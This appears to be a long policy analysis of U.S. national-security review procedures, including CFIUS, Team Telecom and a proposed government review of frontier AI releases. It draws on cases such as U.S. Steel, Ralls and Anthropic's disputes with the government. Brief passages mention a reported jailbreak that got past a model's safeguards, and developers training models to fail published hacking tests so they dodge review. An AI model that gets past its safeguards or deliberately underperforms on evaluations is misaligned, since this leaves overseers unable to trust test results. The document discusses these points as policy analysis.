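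An agency that wants conditions must describe the risk in writing and propose measures to reduce it. The committee has to approve those measures before the co-lead takes them to the companies, so the agencies must settle their disagreements first. In the Ohio case, Homeland Security might want to separate the firm's computer network from the buyer's, while Defense cares most about a guaranteed supply of sensors. Commerce might reply that export controls already protect the designs.

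| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Director of National Intelligence | Up to 30 days of the review |
| Opening an investigation | One voting member is enough | Adds up to 45 days |
| Approving proposed conditions | The committee | No separate deadline |
| Settling disagreements | Progressively more senior officials | No separate deadline |
| Certifying a clearance to Congress | Treasury and the co-lead agency | After the decision |
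| Deciding a referred case | The President | 15 days |

### Why one doubtful agency can add 45 days

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of whether to undertake an investigation* (2020) lets any voting member of CFIUS force an investigation. In its summary of an order on CFIUS procedure, the Treasury Department presented this right as a way to let every member participate fully in each review.

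CFIUS can open an investigation without the three-part risk analysis that must come before a suspension, conditions or a referral, so the member agency asking for one does not have to prove its case first. An official who clears a dangerous deal may have to explain the mistake to Congress years later. Asking for another 45 days has almost no downside for the official, because the delay burdens the companies instead.

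CFIUS investigations can be frequent without any agency being especially suspicious. If each of nine agencies had an independent 8.5 percent chance of objecting to a notice, the chance that at least one would object would be 1 − 0.915⁹, or about 55 percent, which is the share of notices that CFIUS investigated in 2025. This example does not explain the actual figure. Real agencies read the same intelligence analysis and often share the same doubts, and some investigations are close to automatic because a foreign government controls the buyer.

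The rule also protects against clearing a sale when only one agency knows the risk. For example, the Energy Department might be the only member that knows a small manufacturer supplies a part for nuclear weapons. If the other eight members could outvote it on day 45, CFIUS might clear the sale before they understood the problem.

### What happens when the agencies disagree

Staff do most of the work and pass disputes up to more senior officials. Each member agency designates an assistant secretary, or someone of equal rank, for its CFIUS duties. Above them are the deputy secretaries, then the agency heads. At each level, someone has to brief a busy official and schedule a meeting, and the public rules set no time limit for these steps.

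To involve senior officials earlier, Heifetz and Grotto (2025) propose that CFIUS offer mitigation terms only if the deputy secretaries of the lead agencies agree that the terms are necessary. They expect this and eight other changes to speed up the process without materially harming national security. Requiring senior approval would probably remove some weak demands before companies had to answer them. But if the first draft was ready on day 60 and the deputies took a week to approve it, they would use almost a quarter of the time left for negotiation.

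Section 721 contains no voting rule for clearing a deal. A member that sees an unresolved risk must recommend suspension, conditions or referral to the President, and must contribute to the written analysis. If the committee cannot reach consensus, members that prefer another course must justify it in writing. These written explanations replace vague worries with positions that other agencies can examine, but preparing them takes time near the end of an investigation, when little is left.

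When CFIUS clears a deal, the Treasury and the co-lead agency must both certify to Congress that no security concerns remain unresolved, and each must have an official of at least assistant secretary rank sign. CFIUS may send these certifications in monthly batches, so they need not delay the companies. But it is hard for the Treasury to sign one while another department insists that a serious risk remains. One determined agency can therefore keep CFIUS from clearing a deal, even though only the President can prohibit it.

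### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023 Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel, based in Pittsburgh, for $14.9 billion, including debt. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale and supported a rival bidder, Cleveland-Cliffs. The union had many members in Pennsylvania, which both Democrats and Republicans hoped to win in the 2024 presidential election.

The most detailed account of the review is U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel's *Petition for Review* (2025), which began their lawsuit against the government. It is one side's argument, so its claims about motives need caution, but it gives precise dates.

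| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 11, 2024 | The companies submit a notice |
| March 14 | President Biden says U.S. Steel should stay in American hands |
| March 26 | CFIUS accepts the notice |
| May 9 | CFIUS announces an investigation |
| Late June | A second review begins after the companies refile |
| August 23 | The companies ask to refile again |
| August 31 | CFIUS sends its first written list of concerns |
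| September 17 | CFIUS approves the second refiling |
| September 24 | A third review begins |
| December 23 | CFIUS refers the case to President Biden |
| January 3, 2025 | President Biden prohibits the purchase |
| April 7 | President Trump orders a fresh review |
| June 13 | President Trump allows the purchase on conditions |
| June 18 | The companies close the deal |

On March 14, before CFIUS had accepted the notice, President Biden publicly called it "vital" that U.S. Steel remain domestically owned and operated. He gave no national security reason. The union endorsed him for reelection six days later, and he repeated his position in April and September.

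According to Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel, CFIUS took 158 days after accepting their notice to put its concerns in writing. It sent them on the Saturday of a holiday weekend and gave the companies one business day to reply. CFIUS was mainly concerned that Nippon Steel might reduce American steel production. It also thought Nippon Steel might discourage U.S. Steel from seeking tariffs on unfairly priced imports. The companies sent a 100-page reply and, six days later, a draft mitigation agreement.

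The companies revised that draft three times before the President's decision. One version would have barred them from cutting capacity at most of U.S. Steel's plants for ten years without CFIUS's approval. The companies say CFIUS staff never made a counteroffer because the political appointees above the staff had not authorized one. If their account is right, refiling gave the companies time to revise their offer, but nobody in the government would negotiate over it.

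A CFIUS letter of December 14 showed that the agencies were still divided (The Japan Times, 2024). Nine days later, they sent the case to the President without a consensus (Khalil, 2024). He had 15 days to act (U. S. Steel, 2024) and did so in 11.

The agencies' individual positions were confidential. The companies believe that about two-thirds of the members, including Defense, State and the Treasury, found the proposed agreement sufficient. They say the U.S. Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, led the opposition. The law firm Freshfields cites reports that Tai's office pushed for the prohibition and that the Defense Department did not support it. It says agencies with national security expertise had initiated every earlier attempt to block a deal. If these accounts are correct, a minority of members kept CFIUS from clearing the deal, which left the decision to the President, who had already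 announced his view.

The order prohibited the purchase on the grounds that the purchase could threaten national security, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025). It told the companies to abandon the deal within 30 days unless CFIUS gave them longer. CFIUS extended the deadline to June 18, 2025, the date on which the merger contract allowed either side to withdraw. The extension kept the deal pending under the next president.

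President Trump had also opposed the sale as a candidate. In April 2025 he told CFIUS to review it again from the beginning and report within 45 days on whether the companies' proposals would remove the risks. He asked for each agency's position and its reasons. In June he allowed the purchase, provided that the companies signed a national security agreement. They promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028, up from the $2.7 billion they had offered in 2024. They also gave the government a *golden share*, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh or shifting production abroad.

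### Politics in a process with deadlines

Two presidents reached opposite decisions on the same purchase in less than six months. The terms had improved by the second decision, which could justify a different answer, but the earlier proposals already included an American majority on the board, a headquarters in Pittsburgh and limits on cutting production. If the Biden administration thought these terms too weak, it could have asked for more money or a golden share, but the companies say it asked for nothing.

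President Biden's concern had a legal basis, because Section 721 lets a president consider the capacity of domestic industry and foreign control over it. CFIUS told the companies that lower output could cause shortages in industries important to national security, but acknowledged that the government does not directly buy the kind of steel that U.S. Steel makes. The evidence for a security risk looks weak compared with the evidence of political interest, though that does not prove that politics alone decided the case.

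The deadlines worked in a narrow sense. The case took 283 days from the first acceptance to President Biden's order, and three notices allow 285. The second review would have ended on September 23, six weeks before the election, but refiling moved the end to seven weeks after it. The companies had asked for the extra time. CFIUS ordinarily grants such requests, but it took 25 days to approve this one, and during that time reports spread that the President was about to block the deal.

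Officials who must announce a decision by a deadline can still do so without keeping an open mind or negotiating. The second decision came 444 days after CFIUS first accepted the notice. The President's order did not end the matter either, because Section 721 lets a president start a new review of a deal that the government has not cleared.

### Team Telecom before it had deadlines

A foreign-owned company that wants to carry telephone calls or data between the United States and other countries needs permission from the FCC. The FCC asks the security agencies for advice on many of these applications. For years, officials from Justice, Homeland Security and Defense gave this advice informally as Team Telecom, with no official time limit.

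Reviews commonly took nine months and sometimes much longer, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *President Formalizes Executive Agency Review of FCC Applications and Licenses*. A company could answer the agencies' questions and then hear nothing for long periods. Even the FCC could not tell whether anyone was still working on the application. FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly complained to Congress in 2018 that repeated requests for information caused substantial delays, according to another law firm's alert, *President Creates Regime for Federal Review of Foreign Telecom Transactions*.

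The best-known delay involved China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator. Its American subsidiary, China Mobile USA, applied for a license in 2011, and the FCC rejected the application in 2019 on national security and law enforcement grounds, according to RCR Wireless News' *Team Telecom to review foreign participation in US telecom services*. The agencies took seven of those eight years to make a recommendation, according to an analysis published by JD Supra.

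The delay did not expose American networks to the company, because the company could not offer the service without the license. For the agencies, waiting had the same practical effect as a refusal, and they did not have to defend it. Under a mandatory AI release hold without a deadline, officials could likewise keep a model off the market for years without ever finding that it was dangerous.

### When the Team Telecom clock starts and stops

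The FCC had considered deadlines for these reviews since 2016, and its original proposal included a single 90-day extension (FCC, 2020). President Trump set the deadlines in April 2020 with *Executive Order 13913* (White House, 2020), which made Team Telecom a formal committee, with the Attorney General as chair and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security as members. The order gives the committee 120 days for an initial review and 90 more for a second assessment if ordinary conditions would not remove the risk.

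The 120-day initial review begins only when the chair decides that the applicant's answers to the committee's questions are complete. The order sets no deadline for that decision. Suppose a company applies on January 1 and officials send three rounds of questions before accepting its answers on June 1. The initial review could end on September 29, almost nine months after the application, and still meet the 120-day limit.

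The committee can ask more questions after the review period has started. If the applicant does not answer them, the committee may extend the period or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application. The order sets no maximum for the extension. Without this power, an applicant could withhold an awkward answer until time ran out. But the officials who need more time also decide what to ask and whether the answer is complete. The law firm HWG (2020) warned that such discretion and loopholes could make the deadlines less effective.

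Disagreement adds more time. State, the Treasury, Commerce and several White House offices serve as advisers and have 21 days to say whether they oppose a recommendation to deny a license or impose unusual conditions.

| Step in a contested application | Time |
|---|---|
| Applicant completes its answers | No limit |
| Initial review | 120 days |
| Second assessment | 90 days |
| Advisers object and officials seek agreement | 30 days |
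| Chair notifies the President after a vote | 7 days |
| Wait before sending the recommendation | At least 15 days |
| Commerce office passes it to the FCC | 7 days |

If these steps follow one another, they add up to 269 days, almost nine months, before the FCC makes its own decision. That is about as long as the reviews companies complained about before 2020, although most applications should avoid the later steps. The Justice Department's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States* confirms that the process allows extra time when members or advisers disagree. It also explains that CFIUS reviews are separate from Team Telecom's, so a foreign purchase of a telecommunications company may have to pass both.

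It is hard to tell whether reviews became faster. Section 721 requires CFIUS to publish its review times, but the order does not require this of the committee, which must only report to the President every year on how the order is working. The order's time limits are shorter than China Mobile's wait, but judging their effect would require the time from application to recommendation, including the days before the clock started.

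### How Team Telecom settles a disagreement

Team Telecom first tries to reach consensus among senior officials. If they cannot agree, the three department heads vote, and the majority decides. The chair breaks ties, which could occur if the President added a fourth member or one of the three did not vote. The advisers can force another discussion but cannot vote.

A single department therefore cannot block a recommendation. If Defense wants to refuse a license and the other two departments would grant it with conditions, the recommendation is to grant it with conditions. The President learns of contested votes at least 15 days before the recommendation goes out and can intervene in that time. If the President does nothing, Team Telecom's recommendation goes ahead, whereas at CFIUS the President must decide a referred case.

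The drawback is that the only agency with expertise on an issue can be overruled. The system also gives the Justice Department considerable power because, as chair, it declares answers complete, chooses who leads a case and speaks for the committee. HWG described the department as a "Super-Member". But an applicant at least knows which office is responsible for a delay.

### Who would decide on an AI model

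The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) assigns the design of the AI review to the departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security but names no chair. The NSA's Director has the clearest power, to decide what counts as a covered frontier model. That should prevent a long argument over whether a model belongs in the process, but it does not settle what the government should conclude after examining the model.

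| | CFIUS | Team Telecom | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Treasury and a co-lead agency | Attorney General | Nobody named for the review as a whole |
| Who can hold up a decision | Any voting member | Advisers, for a limited time | No agency, formally |
| Who settles a disagreement | President | Majority, then the chair | No procedure |
| Who makes the final decision | CFIUS or the President | FCC | Developer |

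Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in the equipment that runs water plants. Homeland Security wants utilities to have it immediately so they can repair the flaws. The NSA wants three more weeks to check military systems, and the Treasury wants banks among the first users. The order has no rule for choosing among these positions. The National Cyber Director might broker a compromise, but the order does not give the Director the power to impose one.

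The review is voluntary, so no agency can block the release under the order. But the Commerce Department, whose export controls took two models off the market in June, is not one of the three departments in charge. A developer could satisfy those three and still face export controls from Commerce.

The lack of a procedure is more serious because the government has so little time. It has access to an AI model for only 30 days, which is as long as CFIUS and Team Telecom each allow for the intelligence analysis alone. A dispute that takes a week to reach the deputy secretaries would use almost a quarter of that time.

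A wider group of agencies would still bring knowledge that these three may lack. If a model might help someone design a pathogen or a nuclear weapon, the government would want experts from Health and Human Services or the Energy Department, though those departments would not necessarily need a vote. CFIUS consults outside departments when a deal requires it, and in 2025 the Treasury set up its own office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help with reviews.

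The decision rule may matter more than the number of agencies. Take the earlier example, in which each agency independently objects to 8.5 percent of cases:

| Rule | Share of cases held up |
|---|---|
| Any one of nine agencies can object | 55% |
| Any one of three agencies can object | 23% |
| Two of three agencies must object | 2% |

The last rule is fast, but it would ignore most warnings from a single agency. When the danger lies in a specialized field, the agency that knows the field may be the only one to notice it.

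An AI review could combine rules from both committees. As in CFIUS, one agency could send a model to a longer examination, but it would have to explain in writing what harm it feared and what test would settle the question. A majority would decide at the end of that examination, as in Team Telecom, and any dissenting agency could appeal to the President within a few days. These rules would give a single agency with relevant expertise time to make its case without letting it hold the model indefinitely.

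Congress would also have to choose who chairs the review. The NSA has the technical knowledge, but it also collects foreign intelligence and might want to keep a useful software flaw secret. A White House official could settle disputes quickly, but would expose the decision to more of the political pressure seen in the U.S. Steel case. A department head, like the Attorney General in Team Telecom, would be somewhat further from the President and could answer to Congress for delays. Whoever chairs the review, each agency should have to record its position before the President announces a position.

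## Secret evidence and the reasons a company is given

Section 721 requires CFIUS to tell the parties the result of a case, but not the reasons for it. This matters for the timetable because a company that does not know what worries the government cannot propose a remedy. Companies now have a limited right to an explanation because of a lawsuit over four wind farms in Oregon.

### What stays secret, and for whose benefit

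Keeping the parties' filings secret mainly protects the companies. A notice for the Ohio sensor firm would include its government contracts, its cybersecurity plan and the buyer's plans for the factory. Section 721 bars officials from publishing such material and exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. Officials may still disclose it in court proceedings, to Congress and, since FIRRMA, to allied governments that need it for national security.

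This rule binds the government, but companies can discuss their own cases. Lattice told its investors about each refiling, and Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel published a detailed history of their review when they sued. CFIUS rarely replies in public, so much of what outsiders know about individual cases comes from the companies.

Governments classify intelligence to protect the people and methods that produced it. Suppose an informant inside the Ohio buyer reports that one of its directors works for a foreign intelligence service. If CFIUS showed the buyer that report, or even made a vague remark about the director, the buyer might identify the informant.

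The agencies also keep their deliberations confidential so that officials can speak frankly and companies cannot play one department against another, but this secrecy also protects an agency with a weak argument. In the U.S. Steel case, the public learned the members' positions only from leaks and from what the companies believed each member had said.

| Material | The companies | Congress | The public |
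|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Unclassified parts at most | Classified briefings on request, after the case ends | Nothing |
| Agencies' deliberations | Usually nothing | The main factors behind a clearance | Usually nothing |
| Parties' filings | Their own | In confidence | Only what the parties disclose |
| Presidential decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual report | Public version | Classified and public versions | Public version |

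Congress can learn more than the buyer about why CFIUS cleared a deal. When CFIUS clears a notice, it sends congressional leaders a certification describing what it did and the factors that decided the case. Floyd (2025) points out in *Take the Money and Run* that opponents can use a certification against a president if a cleared deal later proves dangerous. That risk gives officials a reason to be careful, and perhaps slow, but it does not help a company still waiting to hear what the problem is.

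A presidential order is public, but it contains very little reasoning. President Biden's order on U.S. Steel in January 2025 cited "credible evidence" that Nippon Steel "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". It did not describe the evidence or the action. President Obama's order against the wind farms in 2012 used the same phrases, which come from Section 721. A president makes the finding the law requires by repeating them, and no one outside the government can tell from the order whether the case is strong or weak.

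### The Ralls wind farms

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, both executives at Sany Group, a Chinese manufacturer. It looked for American sites where it could install wind turbines made by a Sany affiliate, and in March 2012 it bought four companies with the rights to build wind farms in Oregon. One site lay inside restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing practice, and the other three were within seven miles of that airspace.

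*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts the history of the case. The Navy had asked Ralls to move the site that was inside the restricted airspace, to reduce conflicts with low-flying aircraft. Ralls moved it, but the new location was still inside the zone. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

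Ralls notified CFIUS on June 28, three months after closing the purchase. On July 25 CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building, remove its stored equipment within five days and stay away from the sites. A second order, on August 2, restricted Ralls from selling the companies. On September 28 President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to sell.

During those three months, Ralls answered questions and gave CFIUS a presentation, but it said nobody told it what the government was concerned about. The concern could have been the turbines' location, their manufacturer, who would maintain them or something else. Neither CFIUS order identified the threat or the evidence for it.

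Ralls sued, and a lower court dismissed the case. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision, ruling that the President's order had violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking a person's property without due process of law. Ralls owned the four companies under state law, and its interests were worth about $6 million. Before taking them, the government had to do three things:

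1. Tell Ralls what it intended to do.
2. Give Ralls the unclassified evidence it was relying on.
3. Let Ralls rebut that evidence.

The government replied that Ralls had already made its case in its filing, its answers and its presentation. The judges thought this was not enough, because Ralls never had a chance to address the government's concerns or dispute its facts. They also rejected the argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying the companies without asking CFIUS first.

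### What the ruling left alone

The government does not have to show a company classified evidence, and the President does not have to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions. The courts still cannot review his actions and findings under Section 721. The judges acknowledged that Ralls might have lost even with a fair chance to reply. They left the lower court to decide whether executive privilege, which protects some of the President's internal communications, covered any of the unclassified material.

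Ralls won a chance to argue its case but did not get its wind farms back. The government later handed over unclassified documents, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The two sides settled in 2015.

The ruling may also protect fewer companies than it appears to. An analysis published by JD Supra calls it narrow, partly because Ralls had already bought the wind farms, while most parties file with CFIUS before they close. The Ohio buyer would own nothing when CFIUS reviewed its deal, so it would have a weaker claim that the government was taking its property. A buyer that files early, as CFIUS prefers, may therefore have less right to an explanation than one that buys first and files later.

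In practice, CFIUS tells many companies about its concerns, as it did before most of the 2025 withdrawals and, belatedly, in the U.S. Steel case. But the court in *Ralls* set no deadline for doing so. It required only that the company receive the evidence and a chance to reply before the President acts.

### TikTok, U.S. Steel and the use of secret evidence in court

If a court needs classified evidence to decide a lawsuit, Section 721 now requires the government to give it to the judges privately, and the company does not see it.

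In January 2025, the Supreme Court decided *TikTok v. Garland* without relying on secret evidence. Congress had passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government defended the law partly with classified material that TikTok and its lawyers could not read. The justices unanimously upheld the law on the public record alone. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed that choice and warned that secret evidence in court raises serious constitutional problems.

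TikTok lost anyway, which suggests that the government can sometimes win a major security case on evidence its opponent has seen, at least when the danger follows from public facts, such as who owns an app and what data it collects. The case did not settle whether courts may rely on secret evidence when the public evidence is too weak. It also concerned a law that Congress had passed in a public vote, and a CFIUS case involves no such vote.

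The U.S. Steel lawsuit could have extended *Ralls*. The companies argued that President Biden had decided the case before the review began, which made their chance to reply meaningless. If the D.C. Circuit had agreed, officials might have had to consider a company's reply with an open mind as well as receive it. The judges never ruled on the question. The litigation paused during President Trump's new review, which let the deal go ahead.

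### The ruling on Anthropic and the Pentagon

A more recent case shows how much the same court will defer to the government on security. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic's Claude models from his department's systems as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful military use of Claude and had kept its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

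Anthropic challenged the exclusion, and on September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against it two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, reports that Anthropic learned of its exclusion by email on March 4 and received the department's supporting materials on March 19. On June 3, Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to hear from Anthropic after excluding it. They also found that any breach of the statute's notice rules was harmless, since the company had by then made its case and failed.

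*Ralls* required that a company get evidence and a chance to reply before a decision takes effect. Anthropic got both only afterward, and it waited 91 days from the email for a final answer. Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. Bot Mutiny describes her dissent as mainly about the meaning of the supply chain law, which she thought did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product.

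The ruling is a useful warning for AI developers but a limited precedent for a release hold. The Pentagon was choosing what to buy and what its contractors could use, and Anthropic remained free to sell Claude to everyone else. Judges may defer less to the government when it stops a company from selling to anyone. In April the same court had declined to suspend the exclusion, partly because the country was in an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government could not make that argument for a hold on a commercial model in peacetime.

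The law is also unsettled. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The judge called the government's record "slim" and found that Anthropic had not received the process it was due. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

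### How silence uses up the clock

Suppose CFIUS tells the Ohio buyer on day 50 only that it has unresolved concerns. The buyer guesses that the Air Force is worried about losing its supplier and spends two weeks drafting a ten-year supply guarantee. The agencies take another week to reply that the guarantee does not help. By day 71, with 19 days left, the buyer still does not know that the problem is the offices overlooking the test range. If CFIUS had identified the problem on day 50, the buyer could have offered within days to keep its staff out of those offices.

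CFIUS could have saved those three weeks without revealing any intelligence, because a map is enough to raise a concern about a view of a test range. Officials can often tell a company what the danger is while keeping the evidence secret, and the company usually needs to know the danger more than it needs to see the proof.

The U.S. Steel review had the same imbalance. The companies waited more than five months for a written list of concerns and answered it in less than two weeks. An earlier letter would have given the staff several more months to negotiate, though it might not have saved the deal, given the President's public opposition.

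The hardest cases are those where naming the concern would expose its source, such as the informant who reports on the buyer's director. CFIUS can then ask for a broad condition, such as American citizens in every sensitive post, without explaining why. The buyer may resist a condition that seems pointless, which would prolong the talks. That delay is a drawback of secrecy, but it is easier to justify than one caused by withholding a concern that officials could have stated openly.

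### The letter about Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that led to the shutdown of two of its models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the national security concern. It said it understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get around a model's safeguards, but that it had received only verbal evidence of this.

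The letter did give some explanation. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The two accounts are compatible, because the letter identified the users the government was worried about but apparently not the fault in the model that would help them. An engineer could do little with that, since a general worry about foreign spies does not show which safeguard to repair.

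Anthropic had learned more by other means. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but officials could have checked its claim in an afternoon by giving the other models the same task. A chance to respond is meant to produce this kind of reply, but the reply came after the models were already offline.

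Anthropic's staff met with officials almost every day after the letter arrived, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters. Those meetings probably did more to shorten the shutdown than a formal right of reply would have. But they depended on the officials' willingness to talk, and a smaller developer might not get daily meetings at the Commerce Department.

The public knew even less. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. Customers who had lost access could not tell whether a fix was likely to take days or months.

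A lawsuit would have been too slow to help. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit noted that trials and appeals routinely take more than 12 months, while a CFIUS freeze could then last no more than 90 days. The court therefore let Ralls challenge a CFIUS order that had lasted only 57 days and was no longer in force. A developer might use the same argument after a shutdown as short as Anthropic's. It could win a ruling that helped with future launches, but the ruling would come far too late for the launch that was stopped.

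### Should the AI benchmark be secret?

Executive Order 14409 makes the test for a covered frontier model classified. Some of that secrecy is necessary. A realistic test of hacking ability might require a model to break into a water plant's control software through an unrepaired flaw, and publishing the test would reveal the flaw to attackers.

Keeping the test tasks secret also stops developers from training models to manipulate their scores. A developer that wanted to avoid review could lower a model's score by training it to fail 50 published hacking tasks, but the model would still be dangerous because it could do 50 similar ones.

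These arguments support keeping the questions secret, but they are much weaker as a reason to hide what the test is for. Anyone who follows the field already knows that governments worry about models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and the order refers to "advanced cyber capabilities". If the government said publicly that a model needs review when it can break into a well-defended network without human help, developers could use that information to plan, and attackers would learn little from it.

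In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues for public criteria and classified testing methods, citing export control as a precedent. For decades the government published the encryption key length or computer performance that required a license, so companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods secret.

The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability is harder to measure than the length of an encryption key, which any engineer can check. Two honest testers can disagree about whether a model meets a public standard. Public categories have not removed the uncertainty at CFIUS either. Floyd describes American companies as having to guess whether the committee would treat their business as sensitive, although the definitions are in the published regulations. He recommends that CFIUS publish yearly guidance on the kinds of deals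 worth filing. An AI review could publish similar guidance through short descriptions of past cases, without names or technical details.

A reasonable division would give each audience only the parts of the test it needs:

| Part of the test | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Kinds of ability that trigger a review | The public |
| Description of the level that counts as dangerous | The public |
| Retired questions, once the flaws in them are repaired | Developers |
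| Current questions | Government testers |
| A model's results | Its developer, with secret details removed |

Complete secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. A faulty question might make an ordinary model look dangerous or let a dangerous one pass. Publishing retired questions would let developers and researchers check the test's quality without revealing the current version.

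The government could also show classified results to the developer's employees who hold security clearances, and these employees could tell officials whether a finding was wrong or easy to fix. But they could not explain the finding to colleagues without clearances, who might be the people able to repair the model. Their knowledge of the test questions might also influence training. This arrangement would work best as a supplement to a plain written summary.

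### The minimum owed to a developer

If the *Ralls* rule applied to AI releases, officials would have to tell a developer that they intended to restrict its model, share the unclassified evidence and consider the developer's reply before making a final decision. For a model that could be tricked into attacking a bank, the evidence might include the type of attack, the safeguard that failed and the unclassified test results. The developer would have no right to see the intelligence that led officials to look for the problem.

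It is uncertain whether the Constitution already gives developers this much. A developer owns its model before release, so its claim is stronger than that of a buyer that has not yet closed its deal. But its claim is weaker than Ralls's, because a temporary hold would leave it the owner, while Ralls had to sell. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 probably deprives a developer of nothing in the legal sense. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the rule into any law that created a mandatory hold.

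The law would also need to set a deadline for the explanation, which *Ralls* did not do. In a 30-day hold, officials might have to state their concerns in writing by day 10, and report any problem they found after that within two days. A developer told on day 10 that a safeguard had failed would have 20 days to repair it and have it retested, while one told on day 28 would almost certainly need an extension.

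De Mooy would go well beyond this minimum. She wants a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard applied, with only narrow redactions for security. She also wants stated conditions for lifting any restriction and an appeal to a different authority. The conditions may be the most useful of these, because the developer would know what result would end the hold. De Mooy also calls for annual figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. CFIUS can publish such figures without identifying anyone because it handles hundreds of filings. There are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which model a figure referred to. De Mooy would accept that, since she thinks only the technical findings need protection.

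Any such law would need an exception for emergencies, and the Anthropic ruling suggests that courts would interpret it broadly. The exception makes most sense for a model already in public use, because each day of notice is another day of possible harm. Before release, the developer still controls the model and the public cannot use it, so officials could pause the launch for a few days to hear the developer's reply, with little risk to anyone.

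## Reviewing deals that have already closed

Because most filings are voluntary, many foreign buyers close their deals without telling CFIUS. A *non-notified transaction* is a covered transaction that the parties did not file and that CFIUS finds itself, sometimes years after closing. An AI review could similarly let developers release models without waiting, with officials acting only if a problem appeared. This approach works only if someone can undo a harmful release.

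### How CFIUS finds unfiled deals

Since 2020 the Treasury has had staff who look for these deals. According to CFIUS, they use public tips, referrals from agencies and Congress, media reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. *CFIUS* (2021), a DealLawyers.com post quoting the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes case officers searching press releases and bankruptcy filings every business day. *National Security* (2025), another post on the site, quotes the law firm Cooley, which found Chinese investors in about 56 percent of the inquiries it had handled. Cooley's clients may not be typical, though.

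An inquiry can become a formal review in five steps:

1. Treasury staff pick out a deal that CFIUS may have authority over and that may raise national security considerations.
2. They email a senior person at the American company and arrange a call. An analysis published by JD Supra warns that companies may disregard the email.
3. They ask for information about the deal, and the parties must respond. CFIUS can also use subpoenas, including against third parties, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*.
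4. If CFIUS decides that the deal is covered and may raise security considerations, it asks the parties to file, which leads to a normal review.
5. If the parties refuse, CFIUS can open a review itself.

In April 2024, the Treasury Department proposed wider powers for the third step, and they took effect that December. CFIUS could already ask whether an unfiled deal was covered. It can now also ask whether the deal may raise security concerns and whether the parties had to file. No statutory deadline applies before the formal review, so an inquiry can last for months.

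### How many inquiries lead to a filing

CFIUS identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions in 2025. It looked more closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. In two more cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request.

| Year | Official inquiries | Filings requested | Requests per inquiry | Filed before a request |
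|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 135 | 8 | 6% | – |
| 2022 | 84 | 11 | 13% | – |
| 2023 | 60 | 13 | 22% | 3 |
| 2024 | 76 | 12 | 16% | 5 |
| 2025 | 62 | 9 | 15% | 2 |

The older figures come from Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report* and Mondaq's *The CFIUS Non-Notified Docket*. Inquiries have fallen by more than half since 2021, but the number of requests has changed little. The staff may have become better at choosing cases, or the new team may have started with a backlog of old deals that turned out harmless.

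Inquiries fell by 18 percent between 2024 and 2025. The fall 2025 shutdown closed the Treasury for 43 days, about 12 percent of the year, so it could account for much of the decline.

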